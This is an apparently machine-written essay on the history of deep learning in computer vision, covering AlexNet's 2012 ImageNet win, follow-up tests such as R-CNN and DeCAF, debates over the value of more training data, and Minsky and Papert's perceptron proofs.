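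Design is the hardest factor to weigh. Krizhevsky and colleagues give top-5 figures for three refinements: the larger two-card network, normalisation and overlapping pooling. Their gains add up to 2.7 points, which may overstate the combined effect because each was measured separately. The lead over Fisher vectors on the same 2010 test set was 8.7 points, so a network without any of the three would probably still have won. Rectified linear units, which made training several times faster, and dropout, which made such a large network usable at all, may have mattered more. Some indirect evidence suggests that the Toronto design was better than its forerunner from Lugano. On CIFAR-10, a single four-layer Toronto network had an error of 11 percent with normalisation and 13 percent without, whereas the Lugano networks averaged 17.4 percent individually and needed eight in combination to reach 11.2.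 The two groups may have prepared their images and tuned their networks differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one technique.

At the time, the team emphasized scale. On a workshop slide in October 2012, they summed up the lesson as "More data = good", and they ended the paper's introduction by predicting that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 the error of convolutional networks on ImageNet had fallen by a further factor of three. When Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that drop in 2017, they mentioned better hardware, more layers and many technical advances, but not bigger datasets.

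## How vision researchers tested the result and changed course

Researchers first debated AlexNet in person in October 2012, at an ImageNet workshop during the European vision conference in Florence. Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room. Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet, had planned to stay in California with her baby but made the twenty-hour trip after seeing the scores. At first she was incredulous, because most people in the field regarded a neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* repeats the journalist Cade Metz's account that Yann LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". LeCun had good reason to welcome the result, since he had been building such networks since the 1980s.

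Jitendra Malik, who was also there, recalls that the result impressed everyone but that people disagreed about how general it was. The network could name the main object in a photograph, but nobody knew whether it would also help to locate several objects in a cluttered scene, whether other groups could reproduce the result, or whether training would reliably find good solutions.

These doubts were reasonable. The contest photographs mostly show one object near the centre, and Oxford's hand-designed system had beaten the Toronto entry on the objects that were hardest to locate. PASCAL VOC, the benchmark the sceptics trusted, had more cluttered scenes and far less data. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 review of the contest, two of its founders, Li and Deng, count only 5,700 training images for detection in PASCAL VOC 2012. That seemed far too few to train a network with 60 million parameters.

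### Finding objects in cluttered scenes

Malik and three colleagues at Berkeley took up the question of object detection. In their 2013 paper, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues), they write that workshop participants had "vigorously debated" the result, and that the central issue was how far it would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC. Progress on that benchmark had been slow from 2010 to 2012, and the small gains came mostly from combining existing systems.

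Their detector is called R-CNN, for "regions with CNN features". An existing program called selective search first proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes the contents of each box, along with a thin border of the surroundings, to 227 by 227 pixels. A copy of AlexNet then turns each box into 4,096 numbers, taken from one of its last hidden layers. A linear SVM for each category scores all the boxes, and the program discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same category, so that one bicycle doesn't produce five detections. Proposing the boxes and computing their features took 13 seconds per image on a graphics card.

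Much of this, including selective search and SVMs, came from vision systems in use before 2012. The main change was to replace hand-designed measurements with learned ones.

Girshick and colleagues got round the shortage of training images by training in two stages. They first trained the network on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs. They then replaced its last layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with one that had 21, for the 20 PASCAL categories and "background", and continued training on boxes from PASCAL images, a stage called **fine-tuning**. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value so that fine-tuning would adjust what the network had learned without erasing it. Each update used 32 boxes that overlapped an object by at least half and 96 boxes of background.

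The results on PASCAL VOC 2010 were as follows.

| Detector | How it describes the image | mAP (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | HOG, with movable templates for an object's parts | 33.4 |
| University of Amsterdam | Visual words from SIFT and colour versions of it | 35.1 |
| SegDPM | Deformable part models combined with image segmentation | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | Learned features | 50.2 |
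| R-CNN with corrected boxes | Learned features | 53.7 |

In the last row, a further small program learned to shift and resize each box to fit the object better.

The Amsterdam system is the best comparison because it used the same method to propose boxes. It described each box with about 360,000 numbers and separated the categories with curved boundaries. R-CNN used about 4,000 numbers per box and flat boundaries, yet scored 15 points higher before any correction of the boxes. But R-CNN's network had also learned from ImageNet's labels, so the 15 points reflect both the network and the additional data. Learning from additional labels was in a sense the point of the method, since the SIFT formula stays the same however many labelled photographs are available.

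On the 2007 edition, features learned only from ImageNet gave an mAP of 46.2 percent, 12.5 points above the deformable part model. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.2, and correcting the boxes raised it to 58.5. Fine-tuning added only about three points when the SVMs used the output of the last convolutional layer, but more than nine when they used the last hidden layer. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the convolutional features were general, and that fine-tuning mostly taught the later layers how to combine them for the new task.

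Using a deep network did not guarantee a good detector. Another group trained a network to output the positions of objects directly, and it scored 30.5 percent on the same 2007 images, less than the hand-designed part model. R-CNN's score also depended on a seemingly minor setting. When training the SVMs, Girshick and colleagues treated boxes as background if they overlapped an object by less than 30 percent, and raising this threshold to 50 percent lowered the score by five points.

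The matter was still unsettled a year after Florence, when ImageNet held its first detection contest, with 200 categories, in 2013. Most of the leading entries used convolutional networks in some way, but the University of Amsterdam won with a mAP of 22.6 percent using hand-designed colour measurements, with a network only to rescore its detections. A team from Toronto scored 11.5 with a network, and one from Illinois scored 1.0. A sceptic could reasonably have taken these results as support. R-CNN then scored 31.4 on the same test images, and Google won the 2014 contest with 43.9.

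Google's entry had more training data than Amsterdam's, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the extra data from that of better methods. When the Amsterdam team retrained its 2013 system on the larger 2014 detection set, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3. Adding photographs from the classification task raised other systems' scores by 1 to 3.5 points. Better methods therefore account for most of the 21-point rise.

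### Using the features without retraining

R-CNN still required a fine-tuned network. Other researchers tested whether AlexNet's features were useful for new tasks without fine-tuning. This would matter most to laboratories with little data and no graphics cards. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and froze its weights. They ran photographs from other collections through it, recorded the 4,096 numbers from a hidden layer, and trained a simple linear classifier on them. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, did the same with OverFeat, a similar network from New York University, on tasks progressively less like the one it had learned.

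| Task | Best earlier result in the comparison | Learned features | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 30 training images per category | 84.3 | 86.9 | Donahue and colleagues |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 65.0 | Donahue and colleagues |
| 397 kinds of scene | 38.0 | 40.9 | Donahue and colleagues |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, naming objects (mAP) | 71.1 | 77.2 | Razavian and colleagues |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 69.0 | Razavian and colleagues |
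| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 86.8 | Razavian and colleagues |

All scores are percentages. Except for PASCAL VOC, they give accuracy averaged over categories. Several of the earlier systems were elaborate. The best one for indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its detectors for parts of a scene, and the best one for Caltech-101 combined five kinds of hand-designed measurement.

The largest gain came when Donahue and colleagues trained a classifier on product photographs of office objects from Amazon's website and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. The classifier was right 11 percent of the time with a standard hand-designed measurement similar to SIFT, and 52 percent of the time with the learned features. They also tested the network with random weights, and its features did about as well as traditional hand-designed ones. The layered structure was therefore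 useful on its own, but the lead over hand-designed features came from what the network had learned.

For the bird result in the table, Donahue and colleagues located each bird's body parts with an existing method and described each part with the network. That method had reached only 51.0 percent with its original measurements. The learned features reached 58.8 percent without the part locator, less than the two combined, so human-supplied knowledge about birds' bodies still helped.

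In the simplest version of the method tested by Razavian and colleagues, the learned features scored 58.4 percent on indoor scenes, 53.3 on birds and 74.7 on flowers, below the best specialised systems in all three cases. They scored higher than those systems after the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and applied a simple mathematical transformation to the features. It isn't clear how much the older specialised systems would have improved with the same changes, although most of the flower systems already had an advantage over the network because they were given an outline of each flower.

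Razavian and colleagues then tested the network on finding other photographs of the same building or object, a task on which they expected it to do poorly. Lowe had developed SIFT for this problem. The learned features beat other compact descriptions on every image collection except one of sculptures. The comparison left out systems that also checked whether the three-dimensional geometry of two photographs matched. Even so, Razavian and colleagues concluded that learned features should be "the primary candidate in most visual recognition tasks".

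Ease of use may have mattered as much as the scores. Razavian and colleagues imagine a researcher who has "neither the time, GPU programming skills nor large amount of labelled data" to train a network. That researcher could now download one. Donahue and colleagues released their program with its weights, and the program processed about 40 images per second on an ordinary eight-core computer. A group could try the new features by changing one stage of its existing system, without switching fields.

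### Other teams reproduce and overtake the result

These experiments also provided evidence on whether others could reproduce AlexNet. The Berkeley copy had a top-1 error of 42.9 percent on ImageNet's validation images, compared with 40.7 percent for a single Toronto network. Donahue and colleagues attributed much of the gap to a colour adjustment they had left out. They had extended Krizhevsky's published code and thanked him for his help, so the replication was not fully independent.

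The 2013 contest tested the result more broadly. Toronto had won in 2012 with an error of 16.4 percent, using only the contest's images. A year later, nine of the 18 teams in the classification task had a lower error. Oxford cut its error from 27.0 percent to 15.2, and Amsterdam from 29.6 to 14.3. Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone, had an error of 13.6 percent. Half the teams would not have overtaken AlexNet within a year if its success had depended on settings that only its creators could find.

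| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (percent) | Use of convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 | No teams |
| 2012 | SuperVision (Toronto) | 16.4 | One team of six |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | The vast majority of entries |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7 | Almost all teams |

The errors are for entries that used only the contest's own training images. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. The number of entries rose from 123 in 2014 to 172 in 2016. Matthew Zeiler, who founded the start-up Clarifai, had designed its networks using a technique for displaying what each layer responds to. GoogLeNet and the runner-up from Oxford both used much deeper networks than AlexNet. In 2015 Microsoft won with an error of 3.6 percent, using a network of 152 layers.

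### The human score of 5.1 percent

By then, reports that computers had overtaken people at recognising images were common. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft announced an error rate of 4.94 percent on ImageNet and compared it with a human error rate of 5.1 percent, which came from one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues had built a web page that showed a test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator chose up to five categories. Untrained people did badly, most often because they did not know that a suitable category existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first. One, Andrej Karpathy, trained on 500 images and labelled 1,500 test images, averaging about a minute each. His error was 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The second annotator trained on only 100 images, labelled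 258, and had an error of 12.0 percent, about twice GoogLeNet's.

With 1,500 images, chance could move a score of 5.1 percent by about one point in either direction, so an error of 4.94 is not meaningfully lower. The comparison depends even more on who takes the test and how long they practise. Networks would have overtaken the second annotator a year or more earlier, and might have taken longer to overtake a team of biologists and dog breeders. The network and the human annotators also made different kinds of errors. Li and Deng list small or thin objects, photographs altered by filters, and abstract depictions such as drawings among the network's weaknesses. The human annotators tended to overlook a category or to confuse similar species and breeds, usually despite seeing the animal clearly.

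ImageNet's labels also have problems. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the validation images, a separate set that researchers use for testing, and found that recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress had come from learning patterns specific to ImageNet's labelling procedure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the same images again in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels to be wrong, found objects from more than one category in a third of the images, and found nothing from any of the 1,000 categories in 3.8 percent.

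Allowing five guesses makes many of these faults harmless, because a system can name both the strawberry and the apple. But if a photograph contains nothing on the list, a system can only score by reproducing the labellers' mistake. The contest's test images came from the same procedure, so error rates of 3 or 4 percent are probably a poor guide to who sees better. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure. The networks they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, although the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

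AlexNet's 2012 win still stands, because all the teams faced the same faulty labels and a ten-point gap is far larger than these corrections could plausibly explain. The later claim about human performance needs qualifying. By 2015 the best networks were about as accurate as a practised person at choosing from this particular list of labels for this kind of photograph.

### The press and Google

In November 2012 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article on the new methods, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), but it did not mention the ImageNet contest. It gave the most space to another success by Hinton's students, who had won a competition run by the drug company Merck to predict which molecules might make useful medicines. It also covered the Lugano group's traffic signs, Google's experiments with very large networks, and a Microsoft demonstration of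 speech recognition and translation in China. LeCun told Markoff that such jumps in accuracy were "very rare indeed", and Hinton said of the approach that "it scales beautifully". Markoff also noted that the field had a history of misplaced enthusiasm.

This complicates the usual story that a single contest set off the boom. Dotan and Milli quote Zeiler as saying that ImageNet 2012 "definitely" triggered it, and that earlier speech results had not caught on publicly to the same degree. Zeiler is not an impartial witness, since his company made its name by winning the next year's contest. Eight weeks after the 2012 contest, the *Times* reported on work in speech, traffic signs and drug molecules but did not mention AlexNet. The contest persuaded vision specialists first and seems to have gained its place in the public history later.

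Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company in 2012, and Google bought it within months, for 44 million dollars according to Understanding AI. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* announced the sale on 12 March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. Google had already given Hinton's group 600,000 dollars for research. The founders had formed the company hoping that a large firm would buy it for its people, so the price was effectively nearly 15 million dollars per founder. The price shows how scarce Google thought their skills were, but not how much of that value came from AlexNet, since Hinton's group was also known for its work on speech.

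### Who changed direction, and how they fared

The clearest evidence on individual careers comes from machine learning as a whole, not computer vision specifically. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) covers 5,359 scientists who published at least one paper between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. It tracks their papers at those conferences until 2022.

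For each scientist and year, a language program compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the scientist's earlier ones. The result was a persistence score from 0 to 100, with high scores for people who stayed close to their previous work. Bao and colleagues measured impact by how a paper's citations ranked among all papers at the same conference that year, also on a scale from 0 to 100. In simplified form, they then estimated

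impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × (1 after 2013 begins, otherwise 0) + controls

The controls include each scientist's previous impact and the number, standing and familiarity of their co-authors. The full model also accounts for fixed differences between scientists and between years, so its estimates rely on changes within each scientist's career rather than on differences between famous and obscure scientists.

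Before 2013, persistence had almost no association with citation impact (β₁ = −0.002). Afterwards the association was negative (β₂ = −0.177). Ten more points of persistence were associated with a citation ranking about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers per year. The drop in citations was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, so scientists who waited a couple of years to see how the new methods worked out lost little citation impact.

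The scientists who had published most were the least likely to change direction. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about three points higher, and members of large, long-standing teams also stayed closer to their earlier work. Productive scientists may have stayed because they had more papers to lose by leaving, rather than out of stubbornness, and staying did keep them publishing.

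The effect on citations is modest, and several checks reduce it or leave it uncertain. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, so part of it reflects the declining popularity of old topics. They also matched 926 pairs of scientists with similar records before 2013. The more persistent scientists published about 0.84 more papers per year than their matches, but the difference in impact was only about one percentile point and could easily be due to chance. This test has less statistical power than the main one because it gives each scientist a single label for the whole decade.

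A more basic limitation is that the score measures change of any kind, not adoption of deep learning. It would count somebody who left SVMs for an unrelated statistical problem as flexible, and a neural-network specialist who carried on as before as persistent. Scientists whose earlier work was already close to deep learning did publish more after 2013. The study also leaves out papers at vision conferences, so it doesn't show how many specialists in SIFT or Fisher vectors retrained. Its results do make it unlikely that everyone who failed to switch at once saw their career collapse.

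In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and over the next decade the topics of NeurIPS and ICML papers became steadily more like ICLR's. An author's citations therefore depended partly on reviewers and readers whose interests had also shifted.

### Did the standards change too?

Dotan and Milli take this last point much further, arguing that the field found a better method by its existing standards and also changed those standards in a way that favoured the method. In their account, researchers who commit to a "model-type", such as neural networks or SVMs, work on the problems it handles badly and promote the resources it needs. For deep learning these are large datasets, graphics cards and special software. As more people join, the resources improve, which makes the model-type more successful and draws in still more people.

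Suppose method A is more accurate when there are few training examples, and method B when there are many. Neither is better overall, but a contest with 1.2 million training images will favour B. Dotan and Milli argue that by treating ImageNet as the decisive test, the field also accepted that progress should be measured where data and computing power are plentiful. They cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing used to train leading systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

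Finally, they argue that such standards carry social and political values. Expensive hardware concentrates research in rich companies, large datasets can threaten privacy, and long training runs use a lot of energy. Ranking methods by accuracy alone also gives no credit to a system whose decisions people can inspect. So in their view, people who call the shift objective progress are making these choices without discussing them.

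The argument is persuasive about what happened later, but it does not explain well why the sceptics changed their minds. The contest already used top-5 error in 2010 and 2011, when only hand-designed systems took part. After 2012, the decisive tests used benchmarks that vision researchers had chosen before deep learning was popular. Learned features won even on the small ones, such as Caltech-101, which offered 30 training images per category in the usual test, and PASCAL VOC, which offered a few thousand in all. Cost was not a serious barrier at first either, since AlexNet trained on about a thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards. The rapid growth in computing after 2012 could have resulted from the method's success, as people bought more of what had worked, without any earlier change in standards.

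The argument about inspectability is weaker for 2012 than for other cases Dotan and Milli have in mind, such as loan decisions. The systems that AlexNet displaced represented each photograph as tens of thousands of numbers, and no one could tell from those numbers, either, why a system gave the answer it did.

However, the Caltech-101 result also partly supports their view. The learned features scored 86.9 percent there only because the network had first trained on ImageNet. An earlier two-layer convolutional network without that training had scored 65.5, well below the 84.3 of the best hand-designed system. The earlier network was also much shallower, so the gap isn't due to data alone, but Donahue and colleagues agree that a network of AlexNet's size would badly overfit if trained only on such a small collection. A laboratory with 30 photographs per category could now do better than before,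 provided that someone had already trained a network on a million labelled images and was willing to share it.

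## The belief that more labelled images would not help

The million labelled photographs behind these results existed because Fei-Fei Li kept collecting them when many colleagues saw little point in it. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li later told an interviewer. This is a sweeping claim, made with hindsight, and it reflects better on Li than on anyone else. Two studies from 2010 and 2012 are better evidence of what the doubters thought, and they show that the doubts were partly based on careful measurement.

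### How Li's group built ImageNet

Li started as a professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had assembled Caltech-101, and her programs had worked better when she trained them on its larger and more varied set of pictures. She had also come across an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, far more than the 101 in Caltech-101. When a colleague told her about WordNet, Li took its list of words and removed the verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of thing.

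For each category, the group ran image searches for candidate pictures, and a person then had to confirm what each picture showed. Li had done this alone for Caltech-101, over a few months. For ImageNet, she and her student Jia Deng calculated that a team of Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to about two years. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted through 160 million candidates, and three people checked each of the 14 million images the group kept. The bill nearly exhausted the laboratory's funds.

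In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes at length, Li describes repeated discouragement. In 2007, a few months into the project, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." In 2009 the main American vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper, but only as a poster, not a talk. Li then turned the collection into a contest to attract attention. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Support vector machines won both times, with small gains, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

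The mentor's remark was career advice, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Li describes a more specific belief behind such remarks, that the algorithms of the day would not benefit from so many images. For two years the contest results seemed to confirm this belief.

### Comparing people and programs

Parikh and Zitnick (2010), in *The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition*, asked why people were so much better than machines at recognising scenes and objects. People might have a better learning algorithm, more training data or better features (measurements of the image). To separate these possible causes, Parikh and Zitnick gave people and programs the same task.

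The programs were ten standard classifiers, including several SVMs and a small neural network. They worked on five image collections, each with six or eight categories, with between 2 and 100 training examples per category. Most of the features were hand-designed measurements of colour, texture or layout. The people were Mechanical Turk workers, who saw each photograph only as a grid of coloured squares representing its measurements, so that they couldn't use what they already knew about dogs or kitchens. They studied labelled grids and then assigned new ones to categories.

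Under these conditions people did worse than the best classifiers and about as well as the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Their accuracy stopped rising after four to sixteen examples per category, while the programs kept improving. In a statistical analysis of the machine results, the choice of features affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did. The exception was indoor scenes, on which the programs did badly whatever the settings. On PASCAL objects, both people and programs improved greatly when the features were attributes supplied by human annotators, such as "round" or "furry".

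Parikh and Zitnick concluded that people probably outperformed the programs because they used better features. They also predicted that, even with larger datasets, the programs would be unlikely to match people who could see the original images.

The human half of the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the display from coloured bars to a heat map raised people's accuracy from 34 to 50 percent. People also did no better on test items repeated from the training examples than on new ones, so they may not have studied the examples closely, which would explain why more examples didn't help them. The statistical comparison also depends on the ranges tested. The features ran from simple colour counts to descriptions written by people, whereas the training sets stopped at 100 examples per category, about a thirteenth of what the ImageNet contest later provided.

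More fundamentally, features and data are separate causes only if a person has fixed the features in advance. The study's participants had years of visual experience, which had presumably shaped how they saw. Parikh and Zitnick came close to this point in suggesting that human features might be so powerful because they are tuned to many tasks.

### Ten times the training data

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues tested the effect of data directly in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, which they presented in September 2012, a few weeks before AlexNet won. The best scores on PASCAL VOC had risen since 2006, but so had the number of training images, and nobody knew how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more data.

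Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr for the 11 PASCAL categories with the fewest examples, copying the original organisers' search procedure, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around the objects. The original set had 6,167 marked objects in these categories and the new one had 81,075, according to *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), the longer journal version of their paper. The number of marked motorbikes rose from 611 to 8,666.

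Their main detector was a mixture of HOG templates. Each template is a list of weights that responds to one typical appearance, such as a bus from the front or a bus from the side. The score of an image window I is

S(I) = max over m of [w_m · φ(I) + b_m]

where φ(I) is the window's HOG description, w_m is the m-th template and b_m is a constant. The detector uses whichever template fits best. With more training data one can afford more templates, so the team varied both numbers.

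At first, extra data sometimes made the detector worse. An SVM has a setting, usually called C, that determines how heavily it penalises training errors. Doubling the number of positive examples roughly doubles the total penalty, so a value of C that suits a small training set makes the SVM fit a large one too closely. Most detectors of the time kept C fixed. When Zhu and colleagues chose C separately for each training set, more data helped. Unusual examples could still do harm. A single face template trained on all the faces made 900 errors on the full training set, while one trained only on frontal faces made 470.

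With these problems under control, performance rose quickly and then flattened at around 100 examples per template and around ten templates. The curves were similar for all 11 PASCAL categories. Zhu and colleagues concluded that there was "currently little benefit to simply increasing training dataset sizes".

They also checked whether HOG itself had reached its limit, by comparing detectors that used the same HOG features on faces.

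| Detector | Average precision on faces (percent) |
|---|---|
| Separate templates for different views | 76 |
| Part model that finds its own parts | 79 |
| Templates sharing parts, only in arrangements seen in training | 85 |
| Part model with parts marked by people, in any arrangement | 91 |

The best of these part models needed fewer than 200 faces to reach 91 percent, while the separate templates were still at 76 percent with 900. The part model does better because it learns what an eye or a mouth looks like once, uses that in every view, and can combine parts in ways that no training face showed. Giving every possible arrangement its own template would take about 10²⁰ examples. A better model therefore improved accuracy far more than any feasible amount of additional data would have.

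The 2015 version corrected one detail. Zhu and colleagues redrew the PASCAL curves with the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, and the flat parts became gently rising lines, because each tenfold increase in data still added a roughly constant number of points. The rate of improvement was still discouraging. For example, a detector that scored 40 percent with 10,000 examples and gained seven points with every tenfold increase would need eight such increases, or a trillion examples, to pass 95 percent. Zhu and colleagues arrived at the same figure by extending their steepest curve, the one for motorbikes.

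*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) describes a similar result. Part models trained on between 1 and 100 percent of a large set improved roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data and eventually levelled off.

### The case for very large collections

Some researchers had already argued that more labelled images would help. In 2008 Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described a collection of 79,302,017 pictures in *80 million tiny images*, when most work on object recognition used between 100 and 10,000. They had spent eight months downloading search results for 75,062 English nouns and shrunk each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognise most scenes. The labels were poor because each was just the noun used to find the picture. In a sample, fewer than half of the pictures far down the search results matched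 their noun.

The recognition method was deliberately simple. The program found the 80 pictures in the collection most similar to a new one, and each voted for its own label and for every broader term above it in WordNet. A picture labelled "yellowfin tuna" also voted for "fish" and "animal", and many of the labelling errors cancelled out. Accuracy rose steadily as the collection grew from 7,900 pictures to 79 million. The program was about as good as a standard face detector at deciding whether a web image contained a person, although the detector had the full-size image. People were an easy case because they appeared in 23 percent of the collection.

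Torralba and colleagues noted that the collection of images had to grow by large factors to make a difference. They also counted how often each kind of object occurred and found a few very common kinds and many rare ones. Even an enormous collection would contain few examples of most kinds, and they expected researchers to need "sophisticated object models" for those.

Krizhevsky later drew CIFAR-10 from the collection and gave the images new labels. But nobody had checked what the search engines returned for tens of thousands of nouns, and an audit, which Birhane (2021) recounts in *Automating Ambiguity*, led to the collection's withdrawal.

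In 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the broadest claim for the value of data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote mainly about language, where in their experience "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. Their example from vision was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car or person from a photograph and fills the gap with a piece of another photograph. It worked poorly when it had thousands of photographs to choose from, but well when it had millions. Halevy and colleagues suggested that many tasks have such a threshold, and that a billion or so examples might cover nearly every case a program would have to handle.

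Their advice on method has held up less well. They recommended storing specific cases and were wary of abstract representations that a program learns for itself, which they thought were difficult to acquire and likely to lose information. AlexNet's hidden layers learn representations of this kind. Both groups were right that large collections of data would be valuable, but they expected programs to store examples and compare new ones with them, and did not foresee the method that would make most use of the data.

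### Later measurements with deep networks

For several years after 2012, the size of networks and the power of graphics cards grew much faster than public image collections. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, tested what a larger collection would add. They used an internal Google set of 300 million images in about 18,000 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and they estimated that about a fifth were wrong. They trained deep networks on this set, then adapted them to standard tasks such as object detection.

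Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and had not levelled off at 300 million. The benefit was greater for larger networks. On COCO, an object detection benchmark, training first on the 300 million images instead of ImageNet's contest set added about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and about 3 points for a 152-layer one.

These gains are modest for more than 230 times as many images. Deep networks also showed diminishing returns, with a logarithmic curve like the one Zhu and colleagues had found for HOG templates. But the networks started from a much higher level. On PASCAL VOC 2007, R-CNN had already scored about 20 points above the deformable part model.

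Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used several hundred times more data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, training networks on up to 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web. At that scale, performance had almost stopped improving on many of the usual benchmarks, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries. It still rose noticeably on tests with pictures from a wider range of cultures, and for less widely used languages. This fits the long tail that Torralba and colleagues had described, since common things are well covered early on and further data mainly helps with rare ones. The text in such collections was already on the web, so nobody had to label 100 billion pictures by hand.

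### Where the doubters went wrong

Performance did level off in the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, and later work has not overturned their measurements. The mistake was to apply the result to other kinds of models.

In a mixture of templates, another photograph of a motorbike can only adjust the weights of the motorbike templates. It can't change the HOG features or improve the recognition of buses. In a convolutional network, every labelled photograph adjusts filters that all the categories share, so pictures of dogs can improve the edge and texture detectors used to recognise motorbikes. The network therefore learns more from each additional image than a mixture of templates does, and it keeps improving for longer as images are added.

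This kind of capacity depends on how much of the path from pixels to label can change in training, and the number of weights is a poor guide to it. XRCE/INRIA's larger system in the 2012 contest had about a billion weights (a million for each of 1,000 categories), roughly sixteen times as many as AlexNet. But all of them came after the fixed measurements, and AlexNet won easily.

Li's critics made the mistake most plainly, if her account of them is fair, because they took the limits of existing algorithms as a reason not to build the image collection on which better ones could be trained. Parikh and Zitnick are harder to judge. They were right that features mattered most, and their prediction may well hold for the classifiers and features they tested. But anyone who read their study as advice to work on features instead of data would have missed that better features would come from more data.

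Zhu and colleagues largely avoided the error. Their 2012 conclusion included the word "currently" and was limited to the models they had tested and the size of existing datasets. In 2015 they added that other approaches, including deep networks such as AlexNet, might depend on the amount of data differently. Their advice about what to do next was less successful, because they expected the most promising gains to come from sharing and recombining parts, even with HOG unchanged. The general idea was sound, since convolutional networks share filters across an image and combine simple patterns into larger ones, but in 2013 R-CNN made its large gain on PASCAL by replacing HOG.

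## The belief that deep networks could not be trained well

Some researchers thought that networks with many layers were too hard to train, so a million labelled photographs were no use to them. That belief was older than the doubts about data, and people often traced it to a mathematical proof.

### A theorem about one layer

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple learning machine, in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied an abstract version of it. Its input is a black figure X on a white grid. Each of its detectors φ examines part of the grid and outputs 1 or 0, and the machine accepts the figure if

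α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

Training sets the weights α and the threshold θ but doesn't change the detectors. The perceptron therefore has a single trained layer on top of fixed measurements, much like an SVM on top of SIFT features.

A detector that could examine the entire grid might do the whole job by itself, so Minsky and Papert restricted the detectors. In one version, each detector covers only a small region of fixed diameter. They proved that no perceptron with such detectors can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

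The proof needs only four figures, each made of three long parallel bars with a short link at each end. The bars are so long that no detector covers both ends. If both links join the top bar to the middle one, the figure is disconnected because the bottom bar is separate. Moving either link down to join the middle and bottom bars connects the figure. Moving both disconnects it again, because the top bar is then separate.

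If the weighted sum for the first figure is 1 below the threshold, moving either link alone must raise it by more than 1. The detectors at one end receive the same input whatever happens at the other, so the two increases add, and moving both links raises the sum by more than 2. The perceptron therefore accepts a figure that is in two pieces.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't decide whether the number of black squares is odd or even unless at least one detector examines the whole grid. In the smallest case, with two squares, the perceptron should accept one black square but reject none or two. A weighted sum of the two squares can't do this, because if each square alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. An extra unit between input and output solves the problem if it switches on only when both squares are black and has a weight of −2. With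 weights of 1 for the squares and a threshold of 0.5, the sums are 0 for no black squares, 1 for one, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two.

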